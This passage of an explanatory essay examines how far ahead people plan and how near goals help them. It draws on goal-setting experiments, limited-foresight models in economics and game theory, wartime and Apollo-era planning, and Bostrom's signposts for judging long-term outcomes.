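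The experiment provides little evidence about search horizons, because the children had almost no route to plan. The lessons lay on the table in order, so under either goal the next step was to do the next page. Both goals also required the same total work, since seven sessions of six pages make 42 pages.

The children given the distant goal had to work out for themselves how much to do each day. Bandura and Schunk point out that adults often split a distant goal into daily ones, but these children couldn't, because they had not learned to divide. Yet the lack of a daily quota can't have held them back much. A child on schedule would have finished 24 pages after four sessions, or 57 per cent. The distant-goal group averaged 55 per cent, about 23 pages, so they were almost on schedule without knowing it. The near-goal group had finished about 31 pages. If the near goal had helped only by showing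 them how much to do each day, they would have had no reason to go so far past their quota. Encouragement from reaching a goal every day explains this better.

### Business games and nursing inspections

In 1999 Gary Latham and Gerard Seijts compared near and distant goals in a business simulation. The players made toys for prices that changed without warning. Players with only a distant earnings goal made less money than players told to do their best. Players with both near and distant goals made the most money and were the most confident.

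This task required more thought than the subtraction lessons, because a strategy that worked at one set of prices could fail when the prices changed. A near goal could show players early that they needed a new strategy, but it could also encourage them, so the result fits either explanation.

Near goals helped less in a later experiment by the same researchers. Seijts and Latham (2001), in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, had 96 people draw up class schedules. Again, people who aimed to do their best outperformed people with a specific target for results. Adding near goals did not improve performance, although people whose distant goal was to learn ways of doing the task used more strategies when they also had near goals.

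In *The Effects of Proximal and Distal Goals*, Weldon (1998) studied 19 teams of nurses who inspected care homes for a US state. Each team set a goal for the accuracy of its reports, and ten of the teams also set one or two nearer goals. Over the study, the average share of problems that the teams documented without mistakes rose from 26 to 61 per cent. After adjusting for the teams' starting accuracy and confidence, Weldon found a correlation of 0.62 between having near goals and later accuracy.

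The teams worked forward, making each goal harder than the last, rather than choosing a final goal and working backward as Weldon had expected. They ended up with higher final goals than the other teams and gave themselves more time to reach them, almost nine months compared with about seven. Adjusting for the level of the goal and for how much the teams had discussed strategy reduced the correlation to 0.48. So part of the benefit may have come from aiming higher rather than from having nearer goals.

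### Motivation or planning

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed five ways in which near goals improve performance, which Weldon lists:

1. They make the task feel immediate, so people put it off less.
2. Reaching them marks progress, which is satisfying.
3. Success makes people more confident of reaching the distant goal.
4. A sense of mastery makes the task more interesting.
5. They give people a standard for judging progress, so they can change a strategy that isn't working.

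Only the fifth involves deciding what to do, and it works by revealing past mistakes. In the search-horizon argument, a near goal instead helps before the first move, because the person can foresee which option leads to it.

Near goals seem to help even in tasks that need hardly any planning. *Effects of proximity and specificity of goals on performance*, a doctoral thesis from Murdoch University, examined short tasks in which people had to produce as much as they could. People who focused on the near future kept up or increased their rate of work, while those with a more distant focus slowed in the middle. The near focus helped even without a specific subgoal.

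Feedback can also make people less ambitious. Theobald and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies in *How much do people revise their goals* and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. Near goals give people more chances to succeed or fail. A series of easy goals could lead a pupil to aim higher, and a series of very hard ones could lead the pupil to aim lower, even if every goal lay on the best route.

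Evidence from sport is suggestive, but it compares different kinds of goal. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2022) combined results from 27 studies. Process goals, which concern technique, improved performance by 1.36 standard deviations. Goals for personal performance, such as a faster time, improved it by 0.44, and goals for the outcome, such as winning, by only 0.09. A swimmer can act on "keep your elbow high" at the next stroke more easily than on "win the race". But process goals also give quick feedback and direct attention to technique, and either of these could explain the result.

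The best evidence for the planning explanation in people comes from Klahr's work with the Tower of Hanoi. The stacked and separate endings both specified exactly what children had to achieve, but only the stacked ending made an order for the subgoals apparent. About twice as many children could plan four moves ahead with the stacked ending. Encouragement is an unlikely explanation, since nobody set the children near goals or rewarded them for reaching one. However, the two endings may have differed in other ways.

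An experiment could separate the explanations by sending people through a maze laid out like the nine-step tree. Some participants would see three forks ahead on the screen, and others all nine. Within each of these groups, the experimenter would vary the help that people got:

- Some would know only that they had to find the winning exit.
- Some would also get an encouraging message after the third and sixth forks, with no information about the route.
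- Some would see a mark on the correct position after each of these forks, without a message.
- Some would get both the marks and the messages.

If a short horizon is the problem, people who can see only three forks ahead should do as badly without marks as the agent in the tree, winning about 1 time in 64, however motivated they are. With marks, they should win nearly every time. People who can see all nine forks can find the exit without marks, but only by checking many end points. If encouraging messages make people in this second group check more thoroughly and win more often, the gain must come from motivation. Marks would also help this group, mostly by saving them work.

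Experimenters could also use time pressure to change people's foresight. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which participants traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen, with larger disks worth more. People planned several steps ahead, but when resources were tight they preferred planning fewer steps to planning less precisely. If the search-horizon argument is right, a subgoal that helps an unhurried person may be too far away to help the same person in a hurry.

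### Persisting with a chosen goal

Local goals have a drawback, because people tend to stick with a goal after a better one appears. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their goal once they saw the costs, though they had not yet spent any time or effort on it. The usual explanation, that people don't want to waste what they have already invested, doesn't account for this result.

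Attention seems to be part of the reason. In another experiment, participants worked towards a goal while the value of that goal and of the alternatives changed. As they progressed, they took less and less notice of the alternatives, even when switching would have been better, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

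Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness can be useful for three reasons, which they illustrate with someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne.

First, committing to a goal saves planning. A cook who has chosen a meal can ignore the ingredients for every other meal and think only about how to make this one. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, so the cook may drive to a second shop for pasta sheets without considering making a curry instead.

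Persisting with a planned dinner can make sense even when a better one exists. Suppose comparing other dinners would take ten minutes, with a 1 in 10 chance of finding one that saves 30 minutes. The comparison would save only three minutes on average, less than the time it takes. If the chance were 1 in 2, it would save 15 minutes on average and be worth making. Persistence is therefore sensible when better options are rare or hard to find.

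Persistence also protects a decision from temptation. In the morning the cook may prefer a home-cooked meal to a takeaway, but want the takeaway for a few minutes when they pass the restaurant. If they don't reconsider their decision, they act on the preference they had when they could think calmly.

Third, a concrete goal can motivate people when the value behind it is too distant or abstract to guide each action. Holton and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who noted that people take up a sport for exercise or company but want to win once the game starts. A footballer can see which pass might lead to a goal, but would find it very difficult to work out which pass is best for health or friendship. The goal of winning therefore helps with both planning and motivation. It can also outlast its purpose, as when an injured player carries on in order to win and ends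 up less healthy.

A person could keep these benefits without getting stuck by checking only whether the current goal is still going well enough, and looking at alternatives when it isn't. Animals seem to do something similar when they search for food. They leave a patch once it yields less than the average for the area, without first inspecting every other patch. A person following this rule would notice when a goal is failing, but would miss a much better alternative that turns up while the current goal is going well.

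Persistence can be reasonable for these reasons, but in the laboratory tasks people often persist too long and earn less as a result. Holton and colleagues expect people to be more committed when there are many alternatives, when information is hard to gather or when temptation is likely, but it is not yet known whether people adjust in this way.

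## Households and players who look only a few periods ahead

Economists usually assume that people can plan all the way to the end. The standard method is *backward induction*, which starts from the last decision and works back to the present, as programs do when they build endgame tablebases.

Suppose two players bargain over $5. The first proposes a split. If the second refuses, the sum falls to $2.50 and the second player proposes. After another refusal it falls to $1.25 and the first player makes a final offer. If each cares only about money, backward induction gives the result:

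1. In the last round the second player would accept a cent, so the first can keep almost all of the $1.25.
2. In the second round the second player must therefore offer about $1.25, and keeps the other $1.25.
3. In the first round the first player has to offer only about $1.25, and keeps $3.75.

*Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* (Mantovani, 2012) discusses an experiment with this game in which first offers averaged $2.10. Generosity explains only part of the gap, because offers still averaged $1.84 when people played against robots.

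A household's finances have no final period from which to plan backward. Standard models treat the household as a dynasty that earns and spends for ever and has a complete plan for every situation that might arise. In *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, Woodford (2018) objects that even the best chess programs can't plan like this in a game with fixed rules and a definite end, so he models households on those programs.

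### A household with a three-quarter plan

In Woodford's model a household plans spending for the current quarter and k more. It then scores the savings it would have left, as a chess program scores an unfinished position. The scoring rule comes from experience. If the economy has long been stable, with no inflation, the rule is:

value of savings B = u(Y + (1 − β)B) / (1 − β)

Here u is the satisfaction from a quarter's spending, Y is normal income and β is the discount factor. With β at 0.99, the household assumes that $1,000 of savings will let it spend $10 more every quarter from then on.

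Now suppose k is 2 and the central bank promises to hold interest rates 1 percentage point per quarter below normal for three quarters. (This is a very large cut, but it keeps the numbers simple.) Prices stay fixed, and each point off the interest rate makes households spend 1 per cent more in that quarter relative to the next. The household works backward from the end of its short plan:

1. In the last quarter it plans for, saving pays 1 per cent less than usual, but the scoring rule values savings as it always has. The household plans to spend 1 per cent more than normal.
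2. In the quarter before that, the low rate makes it spend 1 per cent more than in the last quarter, or 2 per cent above normal.
3. In the present quarter, by the same reasoning, it spends 3 per cent above normal.

Households can afford this because one household's spending is another's income. If they all make the same calculation, their incomes rise by as much as their spending.

The household carries out only the first step of its plan, then makes a new plan next quarter that looks one quarter further. It doesn't account for this replanning when it plans. It also assumes that other households will look less far ahead in later quarters, because otherwise it would have to think about events beyond its own horizon to predict their choices.

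### Promises that reach past the plan

If the central bank extends its promise to a fourth quarter, the household's spending today stays the same, because the extra quarter lies outside its plan and its scoring rule doesn't account for it. Woodford argues that people learn such a rule by averaging over broadly similar situations, so it can't reflect a policy that nobody has experienced. Both conditions are needed to keep spending unchanged, since even a household with a short plan would respond today if its scoring rule adjusted correctly to the announcement.

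In the standard model, each extra quarter of a promise adds to its effect on today's spending. If prices can move, the effect grows faster and faster, because higher spending raises inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms and raises spending again. The table shows how much promises of different lengths raise today's spending. It uses Woodford's equations with parameter values from Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2020), *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, under which prices respond slowly.

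| Length of promised rate cut | Households look 2 quarters ahead | Households look 7 quarters ahead | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 quarter | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 quarters | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 8 quarters | 3.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 20 quarters | 3.0% | 8.9% | 36% |
| 40 quarters | 3.0% | 8.9% | 260% |

The equations are approximations for small changes, so the 260 per cent figure is not a serious forecast. But economists regard the explosive growth as a fault of the standard model and call it the forward guidance puzzle. The two models give the same results for promises that end within the planning horizon.

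In Woodford's model, a central bank that promises low interest rates for ever raises inflation, because households respond to the cheap borrowing they can foresee. Some economists have concluded that such a promise could instead lower inflation, since low rates tend to go with low inflation in the long run.

Households would not keep an outdated scoring rule for ever, however. Woodford lets them revise it each quarter:

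new rule = γ × latest estimate + (1 − γ) × old rule

The household takes its latest estimate from its plan, by working out how well off it now expects to be with different amounts of savings. The gain γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the rule changes. The household therefore looks forward within its plan but relies on the past for everything beyond it.

### Evidence from the economy and from consumers

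Gust and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to US output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. They assumed that a share (1 − ρ)ρ^j of households and firms looks j quarters past the current one. In their main version ρ was 0.50, so 50% planned only for the current quarter and 25% looked one quarter further. At that value, a change in the real interest rate eight quarters away has 1/256 of the effect of a change today. The gain was 0.14, so people revised their scoring rules slowly.

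This model fitted the data much better than the basic standard model. Part of the improvement came from the slow revision of the rules, which helped the model follow the long rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. But a standard model with separate drifting trends fitted slightly better than any of the short-horizon versions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the basic standard model than evidence of how far ahead people plan.

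Experiments with consumers test the effect of promises more directly. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2023) gave more than 20,000 US consumers different information about inflation and interest rates. In a 2020 draft, they reported that information about rates more than a year away had no additional effect on forecasts, as we would expect if people look only a short way ahead. In the published version, they instead stress that news about current or future rates changed people's expectations of interest rates and inflation by similar amounts, so people saw little change in the real cost of borrowing. A promise of low rates might therefore do little even among people who plan far ahead.

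### Forecasts that must prove correct

Woodford's household is wrong about its own future choices, since it expects to follow a plan that it will replace. In an earlier model, from Jehiel's *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995), players also look only a short way ahead, but in equilibrium they correctly forecast both players' moves within that horizon. Two players take turns indefinitely. Player 1 forecasts the next n₁ moves and player 2 the next n₂, and each chooses the action with the highest average payoff over those moves.

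Jehiel proves that when the number of actions is finite, an equilibrium of this kind always exists and play runs in cycles. In *Learning to play limited forecast equilibria* (1998), he shows how players could arrive at correct forecasts through a simple learning process with occasional mistakes, in which they learn what usually happens next without needing to know why.

An example from Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, shows how this can go wrong even for one person. The agent can stop now and receive 1, or continue and receive nothing yet. If it continues, it has two options:

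- It can take 2, but must then choose between losing 1/2 and losing 1.
- It can take 0, and then choose between gaining 2 and losing 1.

The best plan is to continue, take 0 and then gain 2. An agent that sees one choice beyond the present one would find the last two steps once it had continued. At the start, it knows from experience that it would take 0 next, but it can't see the choice after that. If it weights the two final outcomes equally, it values continuing at 1/2, so it stops and receives 1 instead of 2.

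This agent would have done better with a mistaken forecast. If it had expected to take the 2 and then lose 3/4 on average, it would have valued continuing at 1.25 and gone on. It would then have noticed the better option at the second choice and finished with 2. Correct forecasts about the near future don't guarantee a good decision if the agent can't see the reasons behind its later choices.

A short horizon can also help players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any one round by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) shows that correct but limited forecasts can lead to cooperation. Ewerhart and Winter find that a longer horizon benefits a player in strictly competitive games, but not necessarily in other games.

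### A race with a trap

Mantovani designed a laboratory test of whether people reason backward from the end of a game or only from the furthest point they can foresee. Two players start at position 1 and take turns moving forward one to six steps. Whoever reaches 66 wins 100 points.

A player who reaches 59 is sure to win, because the opponent can move only to a position from 60 to 65. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 52 can secure 59, and so on back through 45, 38, 31, 24, 17 and 10 to 3. The first player can therefore win by moving two steps and then landing on each of these positions in turn.

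In half the sessions, Mantovani added a prize of 30 points at position 40. The route to it runs through 5, 12, 19, 26 and 33, so a player can't also follow the route to the 100-point prize at 66. A player who takes the small prize lets the opponent move from 40 to 45 and win the 100 points. A player who reasons backward from 66 should discover the route to the large prize first, while one who sees only a few moves ahead should first discover the route to the small one.

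The 96 students each played eight rounds, changing opponents every time. They could announce at any point that they would win a prize. A correct announcement earned extra points equal to the distance left to the prize, and a wrong one led to a fine. This gave players a reason to solve the race early, even if they expected their opponents to make mistakes later.

The announcements also helped with the problem that a player who had solved the whole race might go for the small prize first, trusting the opponent to make a mistake afterwards. Mantovani calculated that such a player should nearly always announce the large prize as soon as they had worked out how to win it.

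The results fit limited foresight:

- A player moving at random from a winning position would miss the right move 83 per cent of the time. In the first four rounds with the trap, players' error rate on the route to 66 stayed near 80 per cent until about position 45, then fell sharply.
- On the route to 40, the error rate fell from over 90 per cent to 45 per cent by the stretch that ended at 33.
- Players tended to announce the small prize before the large one.
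- Without the trap, players took about 10 seconds per move until position 40, about 30 seconds around position 50, and 10 seconds again by 60. With the trap, there was another peak between 20 and 40.

Mantovani estimates that most players looked two to four moves ahead, though some learned to do better. In the last four rounds without the trap, about 40 per cent made no errors. This overstates how many had solved the game, because someone facing a perfect player has no chance to make an error.

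Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, found that experienced players in games of this kind exploit inexperienced opponents' weakness at backward induction, both when they are told about the inexperience and when they infer the weakness from earlier moves. Limited foresight also appears with much larger prizes. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2024), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, studied 40 years of the game show *The Price Is Right*. Many contestants seemed to consider only how to beat the next contestant, though choices improved over the years.

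### Whether the horizon can explain too much

If researchers can choose the horizon after seeing how people behaved, they may be able to fit almost any behavior. Mantovani's explanation of the bargaining game shows this risk. It supposes that the first player looks only as far as the second round and assumes that a refusal there would give each player half of the last $1.25, or about $0.63. The second player would then offer $0.63 and keep $1.87, so the first player has to offer $1.87 at the start. This is within three cents of the average offer to robots. But the experiment was already ten years old, and the calculation depends on Mantovani's choices about how far the player looks and how the player values what lies beyond.

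The race avoids much of this problem. Every position short of a prize looks equally good to a player who can't yet see the prize, so Mantovani didn't have to choose a value for positions at the edge of the horizon. The prediction that players will work out how to win the nearer prize first also holds for a wide range of short horizons.

Another reply is to estimate the horizon from data. Gust and colleagues' estimates rule out a population of mostly long-range planners, but they are much less precise about how shorter horizons are distributed. The estimate of ρ ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, depending on the version of the model. At 0.50, about 0.4 per cent of households and firms look at least eight quarters ahead, while at 0.69 about 5 per cent do. A version in which everyone looked exactly one quarter ahead fitted slightly better than one with mixed horizons. National statistics may not contain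 enough information to distinguish between these possibilities.

Ke's *Boundedly rational backward induction* models a person who foresees a fixed number of stages perfectly and uses a rule to combine the possibilities beyond them. Ke proves that the person's preferences between decision trees uniquely determine the model. In principle, then, a researcher could measure someone's horizon from one set of choices and use it to predict that person's other choices.

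A third approach derives the horizon from the benefits of planning and the effort it takes. In Mantovani's model, people look further ahead when more is at stake and less far when the game is more complex. The horizon is predictable only if someone can measure the effort, and the model has no formula for it.

Planning costs also don't automatically produce a short horizon. Suppose an agent in the nine-step tree walks at random until it is d steps from the end, then checks all 2^d end points below it. It wins 2^d times in 512. If a win is worth V and each check costs c, its expected net gain is:

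2^d × (V/512 − c)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on d. The agent should therefore look all nine steps ahead if V is more than 512c, and not look ahead at all if V is less. For a horizon of two or three steps to be best, the benefit of looking further must at some point grow more slowly than the effort it takes.

Mantovani and Paolo Crosetto tested how complexity affects play in the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing makes later payoffs larger, but a player who continues earns less than by stopping if the opponent stops next. Under backward induction, the first player stops at once. When players had to calculate the later payoffs themselves instead of reading them from a diagram, they stopped later. In an earlier experiment, other researchers made a similar change to a more competitive version of the game, and players stopped sooner.

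Mantovani argues that limited foresight can explain both results. When the game becomes somewhat more complex, people reason backward over fewer steps but still notice that later payoffs are larger, so they continue. When it becomes even more complex, they ignore the later payoffs and take the money. To test this explanation, researchers would have to predict which effect a new version of the game will produce before anyone plays it.

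## Plans for a war, a moon landing and the far future

The players in Mantovani's race knew the rules and had eight rounds to practise. People who plan a war or a new technology often don't know the rules and may get only one attempt. They can still work backward from the result they want, which forum writers call backchaining.

One argument against doing this for distant goals comes from chess. Suppose a player decides on move one to win with a king and rook on the left-hand edge of the board. The player has picked one ending out of a vast number, and the opponent's next few moves will probably rule it out. Strong players instead build a general advantage, such as extra material or active pieces, which would help in many endings. They plan a particular mate only when it is near. On this view, people with distant goals should also build general advantages and avoid committing to one route.

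### One decisive battle

Japan's navy committed itself to one plan before the Second World War. In 1905 it had helped decide the Russo-Japanese War by destroying a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Japanese planners expected a war with the United States to end in a similar battle, and they reasoned back from that battle to decide what types of ships to build. They wanted submarines to wear down the American fleet beforehand, so they neglected attacks on American merchant ships, and they also did little to protect their own.

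Japan depended on oil and raw materials from overseas, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost. The Japanese navy did not create a central command for convoy escorts until November 1943. It finally fought a great fleet battle in the Philippine Sea in June 1944 and lost badly.

People often contrast this plan with American "island hopping", in which US forces captured useful islands and bypassed others. American planners had studied an advance through the islands long before the war, although in popular accounts the losses at Pearl Harbor forced the United States to drop its own plan for a decisive battle and build up small advantages instead. The planners also chose some islands by working backward. US forces took the Marianas largely because bombers could reach Japan from there. Japan departed from its own plan at the start by attacking Pearl Harbor instead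 of waiting for the American fleet to cross the Pacific. American industry was so much larger than Japan's that Japan might have lost with any plan.

The case is therefore weak evidence against working backward. The planners' clearest mistake was to assume that winning the battle would win the war. If they had asked how else Japan might keep its empire, they could have listed diplomacy, deterrence, an army able to hold its territory, and control of the sea. The army and the fleet both needed fuel that came by ship, so working backward from either of the last two would have shown the need to protect merchant ships.

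### How many routes lead back

A distant goal is hard to plan for when there are many ways to bring about each step. If there is only one way, a planner can work back from the goal at any distance. For example, winning support for a project may require a presentation, which requires slides, which require figures, so the first job is to get the figures. But if there are r ways to bring about each step, a chain of d steps can begin in r^d ways, so three ways at each of ten steps give 59,049 chains. Far more chains lead back from checkmate, and tablebases can cover them only when few pieces remain.

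A planner doesn't have to choose between the chains if many of them share an early step. General advantages are useful because they are steps of this kind. But which steps the chains share depends on the goal, so a planner who never works backward may build up the wrong advantages.

The Allied invasion of Sicily in July 1943 is an example. An article from NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that the Allies concentrated on taking ground and major cities instead of defeating the German forces. To stop those forces from escaping to the mainland, the Allies had to reach the port of Messina first. They landed far from it, on the south and south-east coasts, and more than 100,000 Axis soldiers escaped across the Strait of Messina.

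Measures of general advantage can also leave out what decides a war. The Tet Offensive of 1968 was a military defeat for North Vietnam and its allies, but it weakened American support for the war. A US planner who asked how South Vietnam could still lose might have identified American public opinion as a weak point.

The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz recommended working backward for political aims and called the result a *theory of change*. Campaigners usually start from what they know how to do, so a blogger who wants a smaller defence budget writes blog posts. Swartz started from the budget:

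1. Congress must pass a smaller one.
2. That takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature.
3. The campaigner therefore needs to know what would persuade those politicians.
4. If they listen to people they trust, the campaigner needs to find those people and learn what would persuade them.
5. The questions continue until they reach something the campaigner can do now.

This turns a distant goal into one that a planner can act on. However, a smaller defence budget is probably itself a local goal, perhaps a step towards preventing wars. An organisation built to cut the budget may keep trying to cut it after a better way to prevent wars appears.

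*General v. Specific Planning* describes how each approach can fail in a person's career. Someone may collect qualifications and money, which are useful for many goals, but become tied to a life they don't want. Someone else may give these up to pursue one ambition, then find that it doesn't make them happy and that they have few other options. The essay suggests that people often need both approaches, first gathering general resources and later using them for a specific plan.

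It also mentions AlphaZero, which gives up pieces that most players would count as a general advantage to get a better position. So what counts as an advantage depends partly on how well a player can judge positions.

### A specification for unknown ground

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt said that companies need strategy because they can't calculate how their choices will pay off, and that if they could, they could just run spreadsheets. He advises leaders to set *proximate objectives*, which Summarist's *Proximate Objectives* describes as targets well within an organisation's capacities.

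Rumelt's best-known example of a "proximate" goal is President Kennedy's 1961 commitment to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The deadline was more than eight years away, but the goal built on existing technology. Rumelt contrasts it with the "war on drugs" and American energy independence, which faced legal, technical or political obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome. He uses "proximate" to mean feasible, which is different from being within a planner's search horizon. An engineer could know that a moon landing was feasible without knowing how strong to make a landing leg.

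To design the leg, the engineer needed to know what the ground was like. In 1960 the best photographs, taken through telescopes on Earth, could not separate two points less than a third of a mile apart. Buwalda (1960), in *The Lunar Environment*, gave engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory a set of assumptions for Surveyor, a series of robotic landers:

- The spacecraft would land on one of the Moon's dark plains.
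- It would meet no slope steeper than 15 degrees.
- Nothing on the ground would stick up more than 10 centimetres.
- The surface would be at least as hard as soft wood and at most as hard as very hard rock.
- Dust was uncertain. Engineers should consider it, but not as a primary design condition.

Buwalda explained that a spacecraft designed for every possible surface would often be too heavy to carry scientific instruments. Suppose a lander built for the assumed surface has probability q of surviving and returns data worth V if it does, so its expected value is qV. A lander that can survive anywhere but carries no instruments returns no data. If only the data matters, the first design is better whenever q is above zero, even if the assumptions are probably wrong.

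The assumptions were not simply forecasts. A radar model in the same paper gave about a 1 in 100 chance of a slope above 30 degrees, measured over one metre. Buwalda asked engineers to estimate whether the spacecraft would survive slopes steeper than 15 degrees, and wanted the assumptions revised whenever new data arrived. Choosing to land on the plains also reduced the risk.

A 2023 summary of Richard P. Rumelt's book *Good Strategy Bad Strategy* concludes that a leader should absorb much of the ambiguity in a situation, give people a simpler problem they can solve, and take the blame if it turns out to be the wrong problem. The engineers then had a goal they could act on, although nobody had seen the ground.

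Surveyor met its aims "to a degree far beyond original expectations", according to NASA. But Apollo Explorer's *Unmanned Space Project Management* reports that it cost about four times the original estimate and took two years longer than planned. NASA headquarters also let the choice of scientific instruments change until late in the project, which caused problems for the engineers. Settling the assumptions about the ground had left other parts of the task undecided.

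Dust remained a problem for the engineers designing the astronauts' lander. In GeoPrac's *The Ultimate Geotechnical Engineering Challenge* (2007), one of them recalls that experts disagreed widely about its depth. The engineer and a colleague couldn't wait for them to agree. Scientists were estimating the depth from photographs of the tracks of boulders that had rolled down crater walls. The boulders had not sunk out of sight, so the dust there could not be very deep, although the landing sites might be different.

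Engineers may also be tempted to change a specification because it makes their work difficult. *The Lunar Surface* quotes a memorandum about the instruments that Apollo astronauts would leave on the Moon. The specification required the instruments to work even when completely covered in dust, which made their temperature hard to control. After press reports that the first Surveyor lander had found no sign of dust, the memorandum recommended treating vertical surfaces as dust-free. Astronauts later found that lunar dust stuck to their suits and equipment.

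### Whether uncertainty calls for nearer goals

Rumelt argues that leaders need nearer objectives when a situation is more uncertain and changes faster. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose an objective is k steps away, and at each step there is a probability r that nothing happens to make it useless. Choosing an objective takes as long as c steps. If people discover only at the end whether the objective is still useful, their average progress per unit of time is:

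progress = k × r^k / (k + c)

Nearer objectives are more likely to stay useful, but people spend more of their time choosing them. The table gives the best whole number of steps when c is 2.

| Chance at each step that the objective stays useful | Best distance |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 13 steps |
| 95% | 5 steps |
| 80% | 2 steps |

The model supports Rumelt, but only where people can easily reconsider and where one objective doesn't restrict the next. A navy can't bring forward a warship that takes years to build. A city building a flood wall has to choose the wall's height now, even though nobody knows how high the sea will be in 50 years.

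In such cases, planners can test each option against many possible futures. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how this could work for flood defences. Analysts simulate each plan in a range of futures and compare the results, for example by the probability of flooding. They use what they learn to devise new plans and revise the list of futures, then repeat the process.

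One rule for choosing between the plans is *robust satisficing*, which means picking a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss two objections to it. The rule is meant for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities to the futures, but it may still rely on probabilities. Suppose plan A does well enough in seven of ten futures and plan B in six. If the analysts split one future in which only B succeeds into three versions, B succeeds in eight of 12 and A in seven. Counting futures amounts to treating them as equally likely, so the choice of plan depends on how the analysts divide them up.

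The other objection is that planners should choose the best plan, judged partly on robustness, rather than settle for one that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad look to decision theory and voting theory for reasons to accept the rule and for the best way to state it.

People can also deal with uncertainty by adopting a policy with no end point. *Good Strategy, Bad Strategy*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Rumelt's example of a grocer named Stephanie. She could change her prices, opening hours, stock, staff or parking, but had no way to calculate which changes would raise her profits. She chose to serve "the busy professional who has little time to cook". She could then see that a second checkout would help with the rush at five o'clock, that prepared meals should replace some of the snacks for students, and that she didn't need to open late. Rumelt adds that she couldn't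 show this was the best policy.

The American policy of containing the Soviet Union during the Cold War gave less guidance. Rumelt says that presidents from Truman to George H. W. Bush struggled to turn it into objectives they could act on. It led to actions as different as the Berlin Airlift and the Vietnam War.

### Signposts for the far future

Distant effects are hardest to use as a guide for a utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compares this person to a chess program that relies on an evaluation function. Governments do something similar when they judge policies by national income, unemployment, inequality and the state of the environment. Bostrom asks what a utilitarian could use in the same way.

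"Maximise expected value" barely helps the person tell whether a particular action is good. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. In practice this means reducing *existential risk*, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently fail to achieve its potential. Bostrom admits that maxipok is still a very high-level objective and will sometimes give the wrong answer.

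Bostrom therefore looks for *signposts*, quantities that we would like to increase or decrease. A good signpost must be visible from afar, so that people can tell whether an action raises or lowers it, and they must have strong reason to think that more of it is good, or that more of it is bad. It is easy to tell whether an action raises the number of people in a lecture room, but hard to know whether more people there would make the world better.

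A small calculation shows why both demands matter. Suppose someone has to choose between two actions. Let v be the probability that they can tell which one raises the signpost more, and s the probability that they are right about whether more of it is good. They pick the better action if they are right about both or wrong about both, so if the errors are independent:

chance of picking the better action = vs + (1 − v)(1 − s)

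The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Signpost | v | s | Chance of picking the better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| People in the room | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 68% |

Bostrom's examples show how hard it is to find a good compromise. Faster progress in computer hardware is fairly easy to recognise. In 2014, Bostrom's best guess was that slower progress would be better, because faster computers would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leave less time to prepare, and let people build it with less understanding. But that answer would change if some other technology were about to destroy humanity and AI might prevent it. Economic growth is easy to measure, yet Bostrom finds it very difficult to say whether faster growth is good in the long run. Preventing medium-sized disasters saves lives, but such disasters might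 lead people to adopt safeguards against larger ones.

International peace and cooperation look good to Bostrom, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular treaty or military alliance will promote them. A more specific signpost usually makes actions easier to judge, but its value depends on more assumptions about what will happen later.

The conclusion can also reverse each time someone thinks one step further. Bostrom calls this a *deliberation ladder* and gives the example of funding nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms:

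1. We should fund it, because it could improve medicine and energy.
2. We should not, because it could produce terrible weapons.
3. We should, because otherwise less responsible people will develop it first.
4. We should not, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
5. We should, because people will prepare seriously only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer.
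6. We should oppose funding, because it would be safer to develop other technologies first that could control the risks.
7. We should not oppose it, because that would alienate the scientists whose help we need.

Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the ladder ends there. Shannon wanted chess programs to score only quiet positions, and *Axiological Stopsigns* gives similar advice for everyday decisions. It suggests looking ahead to a point where the situation is fairly stable and easy to value, and judging the action there. For example, it is better to judge a day at bedtime than at noon. The essay warns that people should still look further when they have time. But a stable point is hard to recognise on Bostrom's ladder, because the next argument may always reverse the answer.

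Chess players know that material and mobility help because they have seen the results of many games. Bostrom notes that people also have a lot of experience pursuing ordinary aims, such as a healthy family and a good career. Nobody has comparable experience of how civilisations turn out over billions of years, so nobody can test signposts for the far future in the same way.

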